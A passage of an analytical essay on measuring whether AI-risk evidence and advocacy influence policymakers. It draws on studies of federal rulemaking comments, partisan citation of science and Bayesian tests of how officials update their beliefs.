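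She rightly gives more weight to the one in three who publicly supported the campaign than to compliments, since parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasn't useful. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of this support the briefings caused. If 15 of the roughly 23 supporters (one third of 70) would have signed after reading a one-page letter, the briefings won over only about eight.

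We also cannot tell which part of the briefing worked, because it combined the names, the poll, the press articles and a friendly conversation. Supporters endorsed both a concern about extinction and a call for regulation, so some may have wanted regulation for reasons other than extinction risk.

ControlAI could use a waiting list to better test whether its briefings increase support. Suppose 140 parliamentarians agreed to a meeting. It could brief a randomly chosen half immediately and the others three months later, and ask everyone for support just before briefing the second half. Some would have to wait anyway, because a small team cannot brief 140 people at once.

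### What 2,664 public comments cited

Private briefings leave few traces, but US agencies keep public files, called dockets, of the comments they receive. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues analysed 40 dockets on AI from ten federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were under two pages, mostly from individuals. They also removed attached reports and copies of mass-produced letters, which left 2,664 comments.

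Tran and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations and the sentences containing them. They compared its results with 101 comments that people had marked by hand. The model found about 90% of the sentences with citations, and about 82% of those it extracted were correct. They then sorted the cited sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites.

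The table shows how many sources each group cited for every source businesses cited, in comments of equal length. An asterisk marks a figure that does not differ significantly from 1.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
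| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, about six for every research article. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited far more law and government material. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case.

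About 56% of 779 commenters cited their own work at least once, but just 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so self-citation was concentrated in particular organisations more than in industry. The paper's discussion says that businesses cite their own research most often, but its figures contradict this. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses.

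About 42% of all citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. No group relied on them significantly more than another. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 38% for universities. A regulator who sees a company cite its own preprint should check whether anyone else has reproduced the result.

Tran and colleagues examined whether companies use comments for *information capture*, in which an industry gains control over a rule by supplying more technical material than anyone else can process. They found little evidence that comments alone work this way, since businesses cited less than most other groups.

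This is reassuring, but the method could have missed some kinds of capture. Information capture depends on volume, and the comparison held length constant, so a company that overwhelmed an agency with very long comments would not stand out. Tran and colleagues also removed the attachments, which may contain much of the material. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research on organised interests that submitted massive comments, seemingly to fill the record with material for later lawsuits. Companies can also influence officials through lobbying, testimony and the press, none of which appears in a docket.

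Counting citations is also an imperfect way to measure evidence. A developer may give a regulator important information by describing its own unpublished test, which adds nothing to the count, and a comment with many citations may rely on weak sources. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources or what effect the sources had on the agencies.

### When to be an honest broker

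Tran and colleagues interpret these patterns using the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates, who narrow the choice of policy, and honest brokers, who widen it. Pielke also describes a *science arbiter*, who answers a factual question and leaves the choice of policy to others.

Suppose a test shows that a model can take over a small company network. A science arbiter would explain how often the model succeeded and under what conditions. An issue advocate might argue that the government should delay the model's release. An honest broker would set out the evidence for and against several responses, such as delaying release, limiting access to vetted customers, paying for better defences in hospitals or waiting for a test on a defended network.

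Advocacy is legitimate when the policymaker knows what the advocate wants and who pays for the work, and when opponents have a chance to answer. ControlAI openly asks for support for a campaign, so policymakers know what it wants. An advocate may choose which arguments to stress but should not hide a result that would change the policymaker's mind.

Officials need an honest broker when they cannot easily hear from the other side, or when the adviser serves people who disagree about the goal. A committee's non-partisan staff would fail half the committee if they presented only one option. A government testing institute may do better as a science arbiter, because its results are useful to every side only if every side trusts them. But an honest broker doesn't have to treat all options as equally good. If the evidence shows that a safeguard doesn't work, presenting it as a serious option would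 mislead the official.

Tran and colleagues consider civil society groups honest brokers because the groups cited many kinds of sources. This conclusion goes beyond their data, which do not record which policies each comment supported. A campaign group can cite articles, laws and government reports that all favour the same rule. An official can learn more by asking an adviser for the best evidence against the adviser's own recommendation.

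### Changing a decision or justifying it

An agency can cite evidence that had no effect on its decision. Suppose regulators decide in March to require safety tests for AI models. In June they read a comment describing an experiment that supports this requirement, and they cite the experiment in the final rule. The experiment helps justify a decision they had already made. If another comment convinces them to change their proposed test because it misses a common failure, that comment has affected the decision.

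Using evidence to justify a decision has some value, because published reasons let courts and critics check the decision. Evidence can also matter without changing the decision, as when regulators would have abandoned a rule if an experiment had produced the opposite result. Finding out whether evidence was used therefore means asking what would have happened without it, or with a different result.

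Alexander Love examined how agencies treated comments in 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' account of the study, about two-thirds of the time that agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

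The legal duty to respond makes this explanation plausible. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, courts long considered an agency's response when judging whether its rule was reasonable, and in about 2015 the Supreme Court described responding as a separate procedural duty. Commenters also think about the courts, and *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026) advises opponents of deregulation on which information will be most useful in a legal challenge. An agency may therefore discuss a comment at length because it expects a lawsuit, even if the comment persuaded nobody.

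Love found no accompanying change for two-thirds of the comments that agencies cited. The agencies may still have considered some of these carefully and rejected them for good reasons, and others may have supported the text as it stood. The comments in the remaining third did not necessarily cause the changes that accompanied them, since an agency might have planned a change already or heard the same request from Congress.

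The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only asked for clearer language, and much less often when they asked for substantive changes. Agencies gave their most detailed answers to comments on a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy in response, so the length of a reply is a poor measure of a comment's influence.

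*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) traced the research cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks, published between 1995 and 2021. Only 5–6% of the cited papers were cited in documents from both political sides.

Part of this gap is inevitable, because both sides cannot cite a paper that has only one citation. But if politics had played no part, the figure would have been 12–13%. Among papers cited at least twice in Congress, both sides cited 31%, compared with the 59% expected if citation were politically neutral.

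The parties also work on different subjects, but this does not explain the whole gap. Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles and still found little overlap. In one pair about the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited studies of how higher wages affect income distribution, and a right-leaning one cited studies of how they affect employment. The two cited 62 papers between them and had one in common.

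We would expect this pattern if each side looked for research to support its position, but it could also arise if the two sides sincerely cared about different consequences. Furnas and colleagues classified a committee's documents by the party in control, and those documents include witness statements. Some of the citations therefore show whom a committee heard from, not what its members read or believed.

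Trust in the source may also contribute. In a survey of about 3,500 political professionals, including congressional staff and civil servants, 96% of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans.

Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that both sides cited the same computer science papers at 20–25% of the rate expected by chance, one of the lowest rates of any field. Papers that both sides cited tended to be older, and fewer were preprints. This is a disadvantage for AI evidence, which is often new and unreviewed. But the documents studied predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show how the parties treat research on current AI models.

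A better way to trace influence is to look for a change that only the evidence in question is likely to explain. Suppose a proposed rule requires ten attempts at each dangerous task, and a testing group comments that at least 37 are needed. If the final rule requires 37, and nobody else proposed that number, the comment probably influenced the rule.

Finding the unusual number is much more informative than finding a citation. Suppose the comment had a 20% chance of influencing the rule. An agency might cite it 90% of the time if it had influence and 60% of the time if it did not, so by Bayes' rule a citation raises the probability of influence only to 27%. If the unusual number would appear in 30% of cases with influence and 2% without, finding it raises the probability to 79%.

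Researchers have also tried to measure influence by recording whether groups got what they wanted. *Policy Influence* identifies coalitions of commenters and codes each one's success by hand. This method covers many more rules than a search for distinctive changes could, but it counts a coalition as successful even if the agency already intended to do what the coalition asked.

### Testing what an audience learned

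The CeSIA essay proposes judging work on AI governance "by minds moved, not by clever papers". It counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. The count helps track attention, but it does not show whether they understand the evidence. A briefing that changed minds with a false claim would also score well. The essay acknowledges its author's interest in the argument, because CeSIA does this kind of advocacy.

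A better test is to ask officials for a probability before and after a briefing, and check whether strong evidence changes it more than weak evidence. The question should be specific, such as whether a particular model can help novices complete a given task. Officials should answer privately, and someone other than the briefer should collect the answers, since people may otherwise say what they think the briefer wants to hear.

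Suppose a group of officials all start with a 20% probability that a risk is real. Half of them, chosen at random, receive a warning from an independent tester whose report has a likelihood ratio of 9. The others receive the same warning from a developer that benefits from alarm, whose report has a likelihood ratio of 1.58. The table shows four ways they might respond.

| Response | Belief after the strong report | Belief after the weak report |
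|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 69% | 28% |
| Learns, but too little | 40% | 23% |
| Ignores the strength of the evidence | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores the evidence | 20% | 20% |

The average rise is 30 points among officials who ignore the strength of the evidence, slightly more than the roughly 29 points among those who follow Bayes' rule. A briefer who looked only at the average change would think that the briefing had worked very well, even though it left half the officials far too worried and the other half not worried enough. The briefer would see the problem by comparing the two reports.

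The test should also include a reassuring report, which ought to lower officials' estimates, and a group that receives no report, in case the news changes everyone's views in the meantime. A factual question, such as whether a simulated network had defenders, can show whether officials understood the evidence. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether they still remember who supplied the evidence.

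### How many officials a test needs

Testing whether evidence changes decisions usually takes many more people. Suppose 10% of legislators would support a safety rule without a briefing and 13% would support it after one. The number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 0.10 and 0.13. 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula gives about 1,770 people per group, or 3,540 in total. The British House of Commons has 650 members and the US Congress 535, so neither has enough members. The email experiment with US state legislators reached about 7,300 people, which would have been enough.

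A persuasive conversation may well have an effect this small. The CeSIA essay cites work by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of that size would take roughly 2,450 people per group.

Smaller studies can detect larger effects. About 200 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, and 59 would be enough for a rise from 10% to 30%. Comparing the two halves of ControlAI's waiting list, with 70 parliamentarians in each, could detect a rise from 10% to about 28%. If the comparison found no significant difference, the briefings could still have had a smaller effect, so the report should give the range of effects that fit the data. For example, with 100 people per group and results of 10% and 13%, the range would run from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a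 rise of about 12.

Researchers can also get more from a small group by measuring beliefs instead of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose officials' estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 40 officials per group, researchers could detect a difference of about 12.5 points between the groups' final estimates. If officials' estimates before and after seeing the evidence have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first estimates would reduce this to about 7.5 points. If officials respond well to evidence, the difference between those shown strong evidence and those shown weak evidence should be much larger than that.

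Another option is to give each official strong evidence on some subjects and weak evidence on others, chosen at random. Researchers can then compare the same official's answers across subjects. Zelizer used a similar design, briefing state legislators on a random selection of bills for each legislator. Several legislatures could also run the same test and combine their results if they agreed on the questions beforehand.

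A handful of interviews can reveal misconceptions that a briefer should correct. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. If one official in five holds a particular misconception, 15 interviews have a 96% chance of including at least one official who holds it. So few interviews cannot show how common the misconception is, but the briefer can correct it in the next version of the briefing and ask again.
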